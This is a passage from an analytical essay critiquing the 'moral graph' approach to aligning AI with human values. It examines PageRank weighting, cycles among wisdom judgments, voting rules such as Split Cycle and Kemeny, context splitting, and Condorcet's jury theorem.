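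It would be better to keep the cards separate and base the weights on people. Each participant would get one unit of weight, starting at their own card. If eight people valued some form of bluntness, they would contribute eight units of weight whether the graph had one card for it or four. Submitting many inferior cards to help a favourite value would no longer work, because extra cards wouldn't add weight. To make this a real delegation, participants would also have to judge at least one story that starts from their own value, as the August 2023 design intended. The comparison between X and Y would still depend on what was below each of them, but it would count people instead of cards.

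A simpler response is to stop picking a single winner and keep every undominated value. The August 2023 design allowed this, because Edelman and Klingefjord described the aggregation rule as producing a set of considerations for the model to use. In the motivation example, the chatbot would get T1 and T2. In the feedback example, it would get X and Y, with or without the near-copies. Everybody's judgment that T1 is wiser than M would count, and the number of losing cards wouldn't matter.

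The drawback is that a value can be undominated because nobody has compared it with anything. If the trial had used this rule, a card that appeared in no story would have been among the winners. PageRank gives such cards the lowest possible score. The rule could require a winning value to have at least one arrow pointing to it, though an arrow may be based on only a dozen or so votes. The chatbot would also have to handle cases where two winning values recommend different answers.

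### Which values could still win

Missing comparisons also arise in sports tournaments, where people want to know who can still win before all the matches are played. Haris Aziz and colleagues study this question in *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* (2015). A *possible winner* wins under at least one way of filling in the missing results, and a *necessary winner* wins under all of them.

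We can apply these ideas to moral graphs by counting a value as a winner if it is undominated once participants have compared every pair. M isn't a possible winner, because no further comparison can remove the arrows to T1 and T2. T1, T2, X and Y are all possible winners, but none is a necessary winner, since participants might still judge some other value wiser. PageRank with a damping factor of 0.85 therefore picks M, the only value above the bottom row of the motivation example that cannot win.

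A necessary winner must have been compared with every other value in its scenario without losing. If the trial's 85 values were divided evenly among the scenarios, each value would need about 27 comparisons. Only 71 potential arrows in the whole trial had enough votes to consider, so it is very unlikely that any value met this standard.

Knowing the possible winners helps in choosing which questions to ask next. More comparisons between bluntness and its near-copies can't settle whether X or Y should guide the chatbot, but asking participants to judge a story about moving from one to the other might. Suppose a context has ten undominated values, which form 45 pairs. Getting 15 judgments on each pair would take 675 judgments, or 225 participants who judge three stories each, less than half as many as in the 2023 trial. Some pairs would probably turn out to be unrelated, and the chatbot could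 then use both values in such a pair without overruling anyone.

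## Cycles among wisdom judgments

Further comparisons narrow down the possible winners, but they can also create cycles, in which every value is dominated by another. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle in the 2023 trial. They ignored its arrows when they picked the winning values, and they don't say which values it contained or how many people voted on each arrow.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* presents its moral graph as coherent because the graph has only one small cycle. The strength of this evidence depends on what causes cycles and how many would appear by chance.

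### Cycles as a warning of power conflicts

Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles where a question is really about who wins and who loses, so that no value can balance the two sides' concerns. They say their process cannot resolve these cycles. They suggest training separate, personalised models or choosing the value by another method, such as a vote.

In the August 2023 design, Edelman and Klingefjord thought that in a power struggle, participants would stop asking what is wise and claim that their own group's value covers the other group's. The two groups' answers would then point in opposite directions, creating a cycle. They hoped cycles would otherwise be rare, so that a cycle could signal a power struggle. The designers would then remove the arrows involved, erase related votes about which values suit the question, and leave the dispute to a more appropriate mechanism.

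Cycles don't reveal the simplest kind of power struggle. Suppose 60 participants belong to one group and 40 to another, and all members of a group give the same consistent answers. The larger group wins wherever the two disagree, so the majority arrows match its ranking and contain no cycle. The 2023 filters would probably catch this case, because 40% is surely a substantial minority, but the 2024 majority rule wouldn't. A minority of 5% could lose every vote under either rule without creating a cycle, although Edelman and Klingefjord wanted the process to resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities". If everyone judges every pair consistently, a majority cycle requires at least three different rankings, like those of the three parents.

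Training separate models also conflicts with the project's purpose. Edelman and Klingefjord wanted one widely accepted model partly because they feared an arms race in which rival groups tune their models to defeat each other. Separate models would bring back that danger on the questions that divide people most.

### Chance, and values without an order

A cycle can also result from chance. Suppose 60% of the public judge B wiser than A, 60% judge C wiser than B, and 60% judge C wiser than A. If everyone voted, there would be no cycle. But if 15 randomly chosen people judge each pair, each majority has a 21% chance of pointing the wrong way. The arrows form a loop if the comparison of A with C is the only wrong one or the only right one. The probability of this is

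0.79² × 0.21 + 0.21² × 0.79 ≈ 0.17

With 101 people judging each pair, it falls to about 2%.

Another possibility is that the values have no consistent order. In the earlier example, one doctor went from telling patients everything to pacing the news, and another went from pacing the news to keeping patients company. A third doctor, who has always kept patients company, might notice that their worst fears come from not knowing the facts, and start telling them everything. Each doctor has corrected a real fault, so a thoughtful participant could accept all three arrows, even though the third doctor ends up where the first began.

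These explanations predict different data:

| Cause of the cycle | Individual participants | Effect of more votes | Breakdown by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power conflict | Each rejects at least one arrow | Cycle remains | Answers follow group lines, with no cycle inside a group |
| Chance | Most reject at least one arrow | Cycle usually disappears | No clear pattern |
| Values without an order | Many accept every arrow | Cycle remains | Cycle appears in most groups |

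Researchers could collect these data with a small study. If the cycle had three values, 100 new participants could each judge all three of its stories, for a total of 300 judgments, a fifth of the number in the trial. The researchers would also need to ask participants about the groups relevant to the scenario. In the abortion scenario, for example, religion might matter more than political affiliation.

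Persuasive writing could imitate the third pattern, so participants who accept all three arrows should also read the stories in reverse.

### How many cycles chance would produce

Klingefjord and colleagues don't compare their one cycle with what random arrows would produce, but a rough calculation is possible. There are 85 × 84 = 7,140 possible arrows among 85 values, counting both directions. Suppose each one appears independently with probability *p* = 100/7,140, or about 1.4%, which gives 100 arrows on average. The expected number of cycles of length *k* is the number of possible cycles multiplied by *p*ᵏ:

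| Length | Possible cycles | Chance that all the arrows appear | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 × 84 × 83 / 3 = 197,540 | 2.7 in a million | 0.54 |
| 4 | 85 × 84 × 83 × 82 / 4 ≈ 12.1 million | 3.8 in 100 million | 0.47 |
| 5 | 85 × 84 × 83 × 82 × 81 / 5 ≈ 787 million | 5.4 in 10 billion | 0.42 |

We divide by *k* because a cycle is the same whichever of its values one starts from. A random graph would have about 1.4 cycles of these lengths on average, and more than half the time it would have at most one. Finding only one small cycle is therefore weak evidence that participants' judgments have a consistent order. The graph has so few arrows that even arbitrary judgments would form few short cycles.

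This comparison is crude because it omits cycles of six or more values, which would add nearly five to the average, although many of them would overlap. If Klingefjord and colleagues also searched for these longer cycles and found none, their graph is more orderly than we could infer from the short cycles alone.

Accounting for scenarios raises the estimate, and accounting for contexts lowers it. If we divide the values and arrows evenly among the three scenarios and allow no arrows between scenarios, the expected number of cycles with three to five values rises from 1.4 to about 4.1, because each scenario has fewer values for its arrows to connect. One cycle would then be surprisingly few. If each scenario also had five equally common contexts, and a cycle counted only when all its arrows shared a context, the expected number would fall below 0.1, and one cycle would be surprisingly many.

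Finally, GPT-4 wrote stories within clusters of similar values, which concentrates the arrows among fewer pairs and makes short loops more likely than if it had chosen pairs at random. But GPT-4 also chose the direction of each story. If those directions followed a consistent ranking of which values were wiser, and participants approved of most of the stories, the graph would have few loops whatever participants thought about the values themselves.

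A better comparison would keep the pairs that the trial's arrows link and choose each arrow's direction at random. Three values with an arrow between every pair form a loop in 2 of the 8 arrangements, so four such triangles would produce one cycle on average. Four values joined in a ring form a loop in 2 of 16. Edelman and Klingefjord released the graph's data with their October 2023 report, so other researchers could run this test. The test would account for the clusters, but not for GPT-4's choice of directions.

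### How much support a cycle can have

If everyone judges every pair consistently, each participant accepts at most *k* − 1 of the *k* arrows in a possible loop, so average support for those arrows is at most (*k* − 1)/*k*. Requiring every arrow to have more support than that rules the loop out. The threshold is two-thirds for a loop of three values, 75% for four and 90% for ten.

No fixed threshold short of unanimity prevents cycles for every number of values, as MacIver (2017) points out. With *k* values and *k* equal groups of participants, a cycle arises if the first group ranks the values in some order and each later group moves the previous group's top value to the bottom. Every arrow in the cycle then has exactly (*k* − 1)/*k* support, which approaches 100% as *k* grows.

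Lower thresholds may still make cycles rare. Balasko and Cres (1997), in *The probability of condorcet cycles and super majority rules*, considered populations chosen at random, with every possible division of people among the rankings equally likely. For *n* options and a threshold τ, they showed that the probability of a cycle is at most

*n*! × ((1 − τ)/0.4714)^(*n*!)

MacIver explains that this puts the critical threshold at about 54%. At that level, the formula gives a number above 1 for three options, which is not useful, and about 1 in 60,000 for six.

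This result is weaker support for a modest threshold than it appears. *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (Tovey, 1997) gives a "disappointing reason" for it, which is that majorities above the threshold are themselves rare. Six options have 720 possible rankings. In a typical random population, each ranking is held by a small share of people, so opinion on almost every pair is close to evenly divided. On average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs would reach 54% in either direction. Such a graph has no loops because it has hardly any arrows, so a chatbot could get almost no guidance from it.

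The limit on average support also helps in interpreting a cycle that has already appeared. Suppose that 100 participants judge all three pairs of the doctors' values. Eighty of them judge pacing the news (B) wiser than telling everything (A), 65 judge keeping company (C) wiser than B, and 55 judge A wiser than C. The three shares add up to exactly 200%, which is the most that consistent people can produce. Everyone must therefore have rejected exactly one arrow, and this determines their rankings:

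| Participants | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | C: Keeping company | B: Telling at the right pace | A: Telling everything |
| 35 | B: Telling at the right pace | A: Telling everything | C: Keeping company |
| 20 | A: Telling everything | C: Keeping company | B: Telling at the right pace |

If the shares had added up to more than 200%, some participants must have accepted the whole loop.

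None of this applies when different people judge different arrows, as they did in the trial. In the example, each group rejects a different arrow. If each group happened not to vote on the arrow it rejects, all three arrows would have 100% support.

Matching stories to participants' own cards, as the trial did, could also hide a cycle. In an extreme version, people submit the value they rank highest and judge only the pairs that include it. The vote between A and C then involves only the 20 people who submitted A and the 45 who submitted C, so C wins and the cycle disappears. The value that more people submitted wins every comparison, so the graph ranks values by popularity, which Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid. The trial's matching was looser, and participants could judge another value wiser than their own, so any such effect would have been weaker.

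### Removing the loop

Designers could treat the doctors' cycle in several ways:

| Remedy | What remains of the cycle | Value the chatbot uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all three arrows | Nothing | Depends on other arrows |
| Drop the weakest arrow | B above A, and C above B | C |
| Find the ordering with least disagreement | C, then B, then A | C |
| Keep all three as tied | A group of three equals | A, B or C |

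Ignoring all the arrows in the cycle, as Klingefjord and colleagues did, takes no side, but it discards the votes of the 80 people who judged B wiser than A along with those of the narrow majority of 55. It also may not produce a tie. Suppose the graph also contains a value about handing the patient a leaflet, with a single arrow to A. With a damping factor of 0.85, PageRank gives A a score of 1.85 and B and C a score of 1 each. The chatbot would then tell patients everything, although four in five participants judged pacing the news wiser.

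Dropping only the weakest arrow keeps more of the evidence. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a voting method that discards, all at once, the win with the smallest margin in every cycle. The margin is the number of people on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. In the example the margins are 60, 30 and 10, so the method discards the arrow from C to A, and C wins. The remaining arrows can never form a cycle, because the method would have discarded the weakest arrow in it, so at least one value is always undominated.

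An older method, ranked pairs, adds arrows from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop. It gives the same result here but can differ from Split Cycle when loops overlap. Suppose an arrow is the weakest in one loop, and a stronger arrow in that loop is the weakest in another. Split Cycle discards both. Ranked pairs reaches the stronger arrow first and skips it, so the weaker one may no longer close a loop and can stay. Ranked pairs therefore tends to leave fewer winners.

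Both methods overrule the 55 people who judged A wiser than C, but Split Cycle is more cautious. Ranked pairs places C above A because C is above B and B is above A. Split Cycle leaves no arrow between A and C, so C wins only in the sense that nothing remaining in the graph beats it. This caution suits a moral graph because C may not be wiser than A even if C is wiser than B and B is wiser than A.

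Split Cycle also limits the damage from giving up independence. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) show in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that votes on other pairs can cancel a win by creating a new cycle or strengthening an old one, but cannot reverse it. PageRank lacks this protection and ranked M above two values that everybody had judged wiser. The effects also stay within the cycles. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) describes a principle that Split Cycle shares with ranked pairs: if most people prefer *x* to *y* and no majority cycle contains both, *x* defeats *y*. With one small cycle in the graph, changing how the procedure treats that cycle would leave every majority arrow outside it in place.

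The main difficulty is identifying the weakest arrow. Holliday and Pacuit assume that everyone ranks all the options, so margins and percentages put the arrows in the same order. In a moral graph, different numbers of people may vote on each arrow, so the two orders can differ. A unanimous vote of 8 people has a margin of 8, while a 60 to 40 vote has a margin of 20. With only 15 votes per arrow, shares of 80%, 65% and 55% are about 12, 10 and 8 votes, so replacing a few participants could change which arrow is weakest. The procedure would also have to store these counts, because the finished graph shows only the arrows.

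### Ordering the values or leaving them tied

The Kemeny rule picks the ordering of the values that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. Ranking C first, B second and A third contradicts 35 people on C and B, 20 on B and A, and 55 on C and A, for a total of 110 out of 300 judgments. The next-best ordering, B, A, C, contradicts 130, and the worst, A, B, C, contradicts 190. With three values, Kemeny gives the same result as reversing the weakest arrow. In larger cycles, it still minimizes total disagreement instead of removing arrows one at a time.

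*Choosing from a weighted tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) compares Kemeny with ten other rules for graphs in which every pair is joined by an arrow. It finds that Kemeny's winner always belongs to the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Kemeny might therefore choose a debatable value from a loop, but never one that lost to the whole group.

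Kemeny's rule produces a complete ranking, which is its greatest drawback for a moral graph. It would have to put igniting curiosity above or below fostering a healthy family environment, although participants saw no such order. It also gives more weight to pairs that more people have judged, so GPT-4's choice of stories would influence the result. The ranking can also be hard to compute. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, reports that finding the winners is NP-hard under Slater's rule, a version of Kemeny's that reverses as few arrows as possible and ignores how many people voted for each. This means that no known method is fast for all large graphs. A single small cycle poses little difficulty, since three values have only six orderings.

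The remaining option is to keep all three values as tied winners, as the Schwartz set would. Brandt and colleagues explain that any rule that uses only the directions of the arrows, and treats the options alike, must choose every option in a three-way cycle. Each value beats one of the others and loses to one, so the directions alone don't distinguish them. Designers face this constraint if their moral graph stores arrows without vote counts. Treating the three values as a group avoids the leaflet problem, because an arrow from an outside value to A no longer breaks the tie. But it ranks A equal to B, against the judgment of 80 people.

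The best remedy depends on the cause of the cycle. If the cycle is probably due to chance, designers should drop the weakest arrow for now and collect more votes on it. If the values have no consistent order, dropping an arrow would impose one, so it makes more sense to keep all three arrows. The designers could also look for a fourth value that covers what each doctor learned, such as staying with patients and giving them the facts they need when they can take them in.

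No remedy is neutral in a power conflict. Dropping the weakest arrow gives the 45 people who rank C highest exactly what they want. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest passing the dispute to a vote, but whoever chooses the voting rule could then decide which group wins. If each participant votes for one value, C wins with 45 votes to 35 for B and 20 for A. With the Borda count, B wins by 215 points to 210 for C.

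## Judging values separately in each context

The cycle among the doctors' values has another possible cause, which is that participants had different patients in mind. Suppose 100 people judge the three values for a patient who has had bad news, and another 100 judge them for a patient who has to choose a treatment. As before, A is telling everything, B is telling at the right pace and C is keeping company:

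| | B wiser than A | C wiser than B | A wiser than C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After bad news | 95% | 85% | 20% | C |
| Choosing a treatment | 65% | 45% | 90% | B |
| Both pooled | 80% | 65% | 55% | None |

The majorities rank C first, then B, then A after bad news, and B first, then A, then C for choosing a treatment, so neither context has a cycle. Pooling the votes creates one, with the same percentages as the original cycle. Dropping the weakest pooled arrow would make C the winner for every patient, although 90% of people judged C less wise than A for those choosing a treatment.

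### Why people may only seem to disagree

Klingefjord and colleagues think that much disagreement about values is of this kind. One person lives in a city and another in a small town, or one is single and another has a family of 12. Averaging their values loses what each of them knows about which values work where. Edelman and Klingefjord similarly criticize the World Values Survey, which asks people whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. Two people may answer differently because one is thinking of a funeral and the other of a vaccine.

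The 2023 trial offers mixed evidence for this view. Participants could pick from six cards as wise for their scenario, and some of those cards came from the other two scenarios. If values were closely tied to situations, people should have preferred the cards from their own scenario, but they picked 38.2% of those and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values generalise to new situations, which is useful for a chatbot but hard to reconcile with the claim that values are highly contextual. The test was lenient, though, because the system showed each participant the cards closest to their own value, which had probably already excluded many that plainly didn't fit. Two values can also both be worth applying in two situations but rank differently in each.

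*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that context matters. The researchers asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 short scenarios, which placed each of six basic actions, such as stealing or performing euthanasia, in 50 different circumstances. The judgments varied with the circumstances. For example, euthanasia scenarios that mentioned explicit consent tended to fall into a group that participants supported.

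### Fewer votes for each arrow

Separating contexts leaves fewer votes in each, which makes the results less reliable. If 15 votes on a pair of values are spread evenly over three contexts, each context gets five. If 60% of the public judge one value wiser, the chance that most votes favor the other value then rises from 21% to 32%. Keeping 15 votes in every context would take three times as many participants.

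Whether it is worth separating votes by context depends on how much people's answers change between contexts. In the doctors' example, support for A over C rises from 20% to 90%, and ten votes in each context would be enough to detect a difference that large more than 80% of the time. A rise from 40% to 60% also reverses the majority, but detecting it as reliably would take about 100 votes in each context. The trial had too few votes to distinguish most differences of that size from chance. A cautious designer might pool the votes on a pair of values until they clearly differ between contexts, though this would hide some real differences for a while.

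It isn't clear how finely the trial divided its contexts. Klingefjord and colleagues show winning values for two contexts in each scenario, but they also write that the context in their experiments was "simply the prompt", which would mean three contexts in all.

### Filing every dispute as a difference of context

A designer can make any disagreement disappear by adding enough contexts. The three parents whose rankings formed a cycle might all agree that family harmony comes first when a family quarrels a lot, curiosity when a child is bored, and discipline when a child has no routine. If so, they never really disagreed. But a designer could also create a separate context for each parent's view, such as "when advising a parent who puts discipline first." Each parent's top value would then win in one context, which would remove the cycle without producing a collective judgment.

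Separating values by context settles a dispute only if people on both sides accept the results in each context. For example, a context such as "when advising a Christian" would have recorded the restriction wanted by the participant who submitted "Religious Adherence", but she would still have objected to whatever helped a Muslim user follow Islam, so the dispute would have continued in a narrower context.

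Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, study a related problem mathematically. They combine moral theories instead of people's judgments, and give each theory a weight that reflects its support. They then let the context change the weights, separately for each action. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin, which is scarce because of a military blockade, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Two theories score the rooms:

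| | Weight before context | Left room | Right room | Adjusted weight for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 0.87 |

Before any adjustment, the left room wins by 2.2 to 1.2. But the robot has too little computing power to predict consequences reliably. Two-level utilitarianism applies a simple rule about saving lives to the right room, which needs no predictions, so its weight for that room rises to 0.87. The weights for the left room stay the same because both theories rely on predictions there. The right room now scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 and wins, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the Pareto condition, applied to theories instead of people.

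Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, because the groups are mixed in different proportions. However, the reversal in their example depends on two-level utilitarianism giving higher scores to everything. If we subtract 3 from both of its scores, it still scores the left room higher by the same margin, but the left room now wins 1 to 0. When each theory has the same weight for both rooms, a subtraction like this can never change the winner. Unless the theories' zero points mean something, the robot should go left.

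They also prove that if context can shift the weights to any positive values, a broad class of aggregation methods, including the standard one in their field, will sometimes violate the Pareto condition. Both adjustment rules they examine give context this much influence, though they don't claim that agents should use either. A practical worry is who supplies the numbers, since the robot goes right when the model assigns act utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 in that room but would go left at 0.25.

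A moral graph avoids this particular reversal, because people compare both values in the same context and every vote counts equally. But someone who can define the contexts freely has similar influence over which value wins.

### Who names the contexts

In the trial, a language model wrote the context phrases from the scenarios, and the wording can favour one side. "When motivation is an issue" suggests that the boy who won't do his homework lacks motivation, which curiosity would naturally remedy. "When a child neglects his duties" describes the same boy but makes discipline look more relevant. Whoever writes the model's instructions therefore influences which disputes appear in the graph and which are split into separate contexts.

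Edelman and Klingefjord answer that the phrases are "run past users when they vote for the edge". This guards against phrases that make no sense, but only weakly against slanted ones. Participants had no way to answer that the context was badly described, and they didn't see other phrases the model could have used. Showing two randomly chosen groups the same story with different phrases would show how much the wording matters. Participants could also write or choose the phrase themselves.

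Another option is to derive contexts from people's judgments. The system that Morlat and colleagues built takes the scenarios for an action one at a time and compares the mix of blame, neutrality and support each received with the mixes in its existing contexts. A scenario joins the closest context if their mixes are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. The system also merges contexts that become nearly alike. A similar method for moral graphs would ask about the same pair of values in many situations and put situations with different voting patterns in separate contexts. Everyone's answers about a situation would stay together, so an even split would remain after the grouping. This would make it harder to treat disputes between people as differences of context.

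This doesn't remove the designer's influence. Two numerical thresholds determine how readily the system creates and merges contexts, and Morlat and colleagues chose them using artificial data. They also use a language model to identify the action in each scenario, and the prompt affects how well the scenarios are grouped. One model scored 0.75 with one prompt and 0.89 with another, where 1 means a perfect grouping by action.

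Klingefjord and colleagues report that language models already extract moral contexts from a conversation well. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In that study, 22 models judged moral dilemmas with varying details. Nearly all the models changed their judgments with the details, but the details that affected them most were not the ones that affected people most. A model that agreed with people about the basic dilemma didn't necessarily respond to context as they did. This evidence is indirect, since the models were judging dilemmas and not naming contexts, but a model that names a context may still leave out the detail a person would have considered decisive.

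### When several contexts match

In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, a GPT-4 chatbot also uses the phrases on the graph's arrows to choose values for each reply. It describes the current state of the conversation in short phrases, matches them to those on the arrows, and answers using the values it retrieves. Edelman and Klingefjord hope that limiting each value to a stretch of conversation will stop a model from pushing any one value too far.

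The matching relies on a model's reading of plain text. Edelman and colleagues criticise written AI principles for the same reliance, because a model has to reinterpret them in every new situation and may do so inconsistently. A values card describes in detail what to attend to, but a phrase such as "when the user is in distress" doesn't specify how upset the user has to be.

Several phrases may also match at once. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a user who asks for advice on a tough question and later starts to panic. A different value then applies, so they conclude that the branches of the graph for one prompt "mutually support each other" and don't compete. This conclusion is reasonable when one context replaces another, but a user can be distressed and have a decision to make at the same time.

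Suppose the girl in the abortion scenario writes late at night that she can't stop crying and has to tell the clinic by morning whether she is coming. In the context of distress, the winning value is to look for signs that she is calming down and for pressures that could be lifted from her. In the context of a decision, it is to consider the facts she needs and the time she has left. These values largely support each other, since a calmer person usually decides better and a reply can comfort her before it sets out her options. One answer can draw on several values in the format used by the Meaning Alignment Institute's WiseLLama model, which labels passages of its answers with the situation and the consideration behind them.

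But the two values conflict over whether to remind her of the deadline. The reply should leave it out if the aim is to relieve the pressure on her, but mention it if the aim is to give her the facts she needs. It can't do both, and labelling the passages doesn't help with that choice.

The graph can't settle this, because each value won in a different context. PageRank scores aren't comparable across contexts, since they depend on how many cards each context has and how the arrows connect them. Participants could compare the two values directly in both contexts, but they might prefer comfort for distress and information for decisions, which is the original difficulty. The chatbot needs a rule for combining the rankings from different contexts. This is an aggregation problem with contexts in place of voters, and Arrow's theorem applies once there are three values to rank. Three matching contexts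 could rank three values in the same pattern as the three parents.

Giving each context one vote also lets overlapping contexts skew the result. If the graph has separate phrases for distress, panic and feeling overwhelmed, all three may match the girl's message, and comfort would then get three votes to one.

The August 2023 design by Edelman and Klingefjord uses two functions here. One selects the part of the graph that is morally similar to the user's prompt, and the other picks the wisest values from that part. They thought existing models could probably judge moral similarity well, and saw the second function as the only significant challenge. But if the selected part covers two contexts, the second function may pool them again, and the doctors' cycle can come back. With PageRank, pooling can even select a value that loses in both contexts. Suppose X has arrows from the same three values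 in each context, while Y has arrows from two values in one context and two different values in the other. With a damping factor of 0.85, X wins each context by 3.55 to 2.7. In the pooled graph, Y has arrows from four values to X's three, and wins by 4.4 to 3.55.

Training a model to prefer responses based on higher-ranked values, as Klingefjord and colleagues suggest, raises the same difficulty. If two contexts apply to the girl's message and rank comfort and information in opposite orders, the model would be trained on contradictory preferences. It would learn something like an average of the two, which the contexts were supposed to prevent.

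If the chatbot follows the closest match, the outcome might depend on whether the girl mentions her tears or her deadline first. A sounder approach is to treat the combination as its own context, such as "when someone in distress has to decide soon", and ask participants about it. But ten basic contexts form 45 pairs, and collecting 15 votes on each of ten arrows per pair would take 6,750 judgments, or 2,250 participants judging three stories each. It may be better for the chatbot to ask the girl whether she wants to talk about the decision now or catch her breath first. Her answer, rather than the graph, would then determine what the chatbot does in that conversation.

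## Whether majorities find the wiser value

Arrow's theorem treats people as having rival rankings that a procedure must reconcile. A defender of the moral graph could say that participants who judge whether a narrator became wiser are instead making estimates, much as jurors estimate whether a defendant is guilty, and that the best way to combine estimates is the one most often right. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls this the "rationalist" view of voting, on which people disagree because some of them misjudge the options. The "relativist" view, which dominates modern social choice theory, holds that they disagree because they have different preferences or values, and that the aim is a fair compromise.

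Klingefjord and colleagues need something like the rationalist view because they want a procedure that finds wiser values as more people take part. For that to work, accuracy has to improve with the number of participants.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that majorities are likely to be right under certain conditions. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that everyone has the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is greater than 50% (competence), and that whether one person is right doesn't affect anyone else's chance of being right (independence). Among groups with an odd number of members, which avoids ties, larger ones are then more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

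If each person is right 60% of the time, the probability that at least three out of five are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Suppose each voter reads a story about a person who moves from one value to another, and has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether that person became wiser. If voters judge independently, a majority of 15 voters will be right about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The 60% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often people judge such stories correctly.

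These figures average over all the ways a vote can turn out, but we can also calculate the odds that the majority is right in a particular vote. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each vote in the winning margin multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In Young's example, 100 people split 55 to 45, so the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. An arrow that wins by 8 votes to 7 has odds of only 1.5 to 1, which makes it no more reliable than one person's opinion. A unanimous vote of 8 people gives odds of about 26 to 1, and a 60 to 40 vote gives about 3,300 to 1. On these assumptions, designers looking for the weakest arrow in a loop should compare margins, not percentages.

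### What a chain of arrows can carry

Errors accumulate along a chain. If arrows run from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, and each has a 79% chance of being right, all three are right about 49% of the time.

D may still be wiser than A when one of the arrows is wrong. Suppose the four values have a true order, and every order was equally likely before the votes. Averaged over all 24 orders, a chain of three such arrows makes it about 70% likely that D is wiser than A. A direct vote between A and D by 15 people would make it 79% likely with a third as many judgments, and a direct vote using all 45 judgments would be right about 91% of the time. The 70% is generous, because it assumes that wisdom carries over from one arrow to the next.

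Indirect votes are therefore useful evidence when nobody has compared two values, but a poor substitute for asking.

Adding participants improves accuracy only if more people judge each pair. In Condorcet's theorem, every new voter answers the same question, but in the moral graph procedure, each new participant judges three stories and may also bring new values. If participants and values both doubled, there would be twice as many votes but about four times as many pairs. GPT-4 writes stories for only some pairs, so the votes need not spread that thinly. Still, the procedure would have to direct new participants to existing arrows to get the benefit Condorcet described.

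### The most likely order

Young extends Condorcet's reasoning to three or more options. Assume that there is a true order, that each person judges each pair correctly with probability *p*, and that all these judgments are independent. If *M* is the total number of judgments and *s* is the number that agree with a given order, the probability of getting exactly those votes when that order is true is proportional to

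*p*ˢ × (1 − *p*)ᴹ⁻ˢ

Since *p* is more than one half, this is largest for the order that agrees with the most judgments. That order is therefore the best estimate of the true one, and it is the ranking the Kemeny rule picks. Young points out that it also works as a compromise, because it is the median of people's opinions.

In the cycle among the doctors' values, ranking keeping company first, pacing the news second and telling everything third agrees with 190 of the 300 judgments. The next-best order agrees with 170. If people are right 60% of the time, these judgments are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as probable if the first order is correct as if the second is. On this reading, the cycle is just the result of errors in people's judgments, and the correct order is fairly clear.

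A chatbot needs only the best value, though, and Young (1988) notes in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the Borda count sometimes estimates the single best option more accurately. To check this here, we can add up, for each value, the probabilities of the two orders that rank it first. Keeping company is still the most likely to be best unless people are right less than about 50.3% of the time, in which case the most likely is pacing the news, the Borda winner.

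Young's ranking also has a limited form of independence, in that leaving out the lowest-ranked options never changes the order of the others. Somebody who submitted several inferior cards could not use them to change the order at the top, though they could with PageRank.

But the odds of 3,300 to 1 depend on treating 300 judgments as independent. The judgments in the doctors' example came from only 100 people, each of whom made three that formed a consistent ranking, and even different people's errors may be related.

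### One story, many readers

Everyone who votes on an arrow reads the same story, written by GPT-4. The participants answer separately, but this doesn't make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, shared evidence and shared ways of seeing a question create correlations between votes even when no voter influences another. If a story obscures what a parent loses by giving up discipline, it does so for all 15 readers.

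One could restore independence by considering each story separately, since readers of a given story may still err for their own reasons. But then competence has to hold for every story, including the misleading ones. A reader who approves of most well-told stories will usually be wrong about those whose narrator didn't become wiser.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that voters "notoriously" violate independence, and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. It requires only that people face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence. An invented case shows the effect. Three-quarters of the stories are fair, and each reader of a fair story is right 70% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each reader of those is right 30% of the time. Overall, a reader is still right 60% of the time:

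| Voters on the arrow | Independent errors | Errors shared through the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 15 | 79% | 72% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

However many people vote, the majority can't be right more than 75% of the time, because it is wrong whenever the story is misleading. All three arrows in a chain would be right at most 42% of the time, if the stories mislead independently.

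Majorities may not find the wiser value, because GPT-4 writes all the stories that participants judge. If it tends to make gentle values sound wiser than strict ones, it will do so throughout the graph. These errors would be consistent with each other, so they could make the graph look coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when voters imitate a few opinion leaders, their majority is no more reliable than a few independent people. If every participant followed GPT-4, the judgments of all 500 would add no evidence beyond GPT-4's own opinion.

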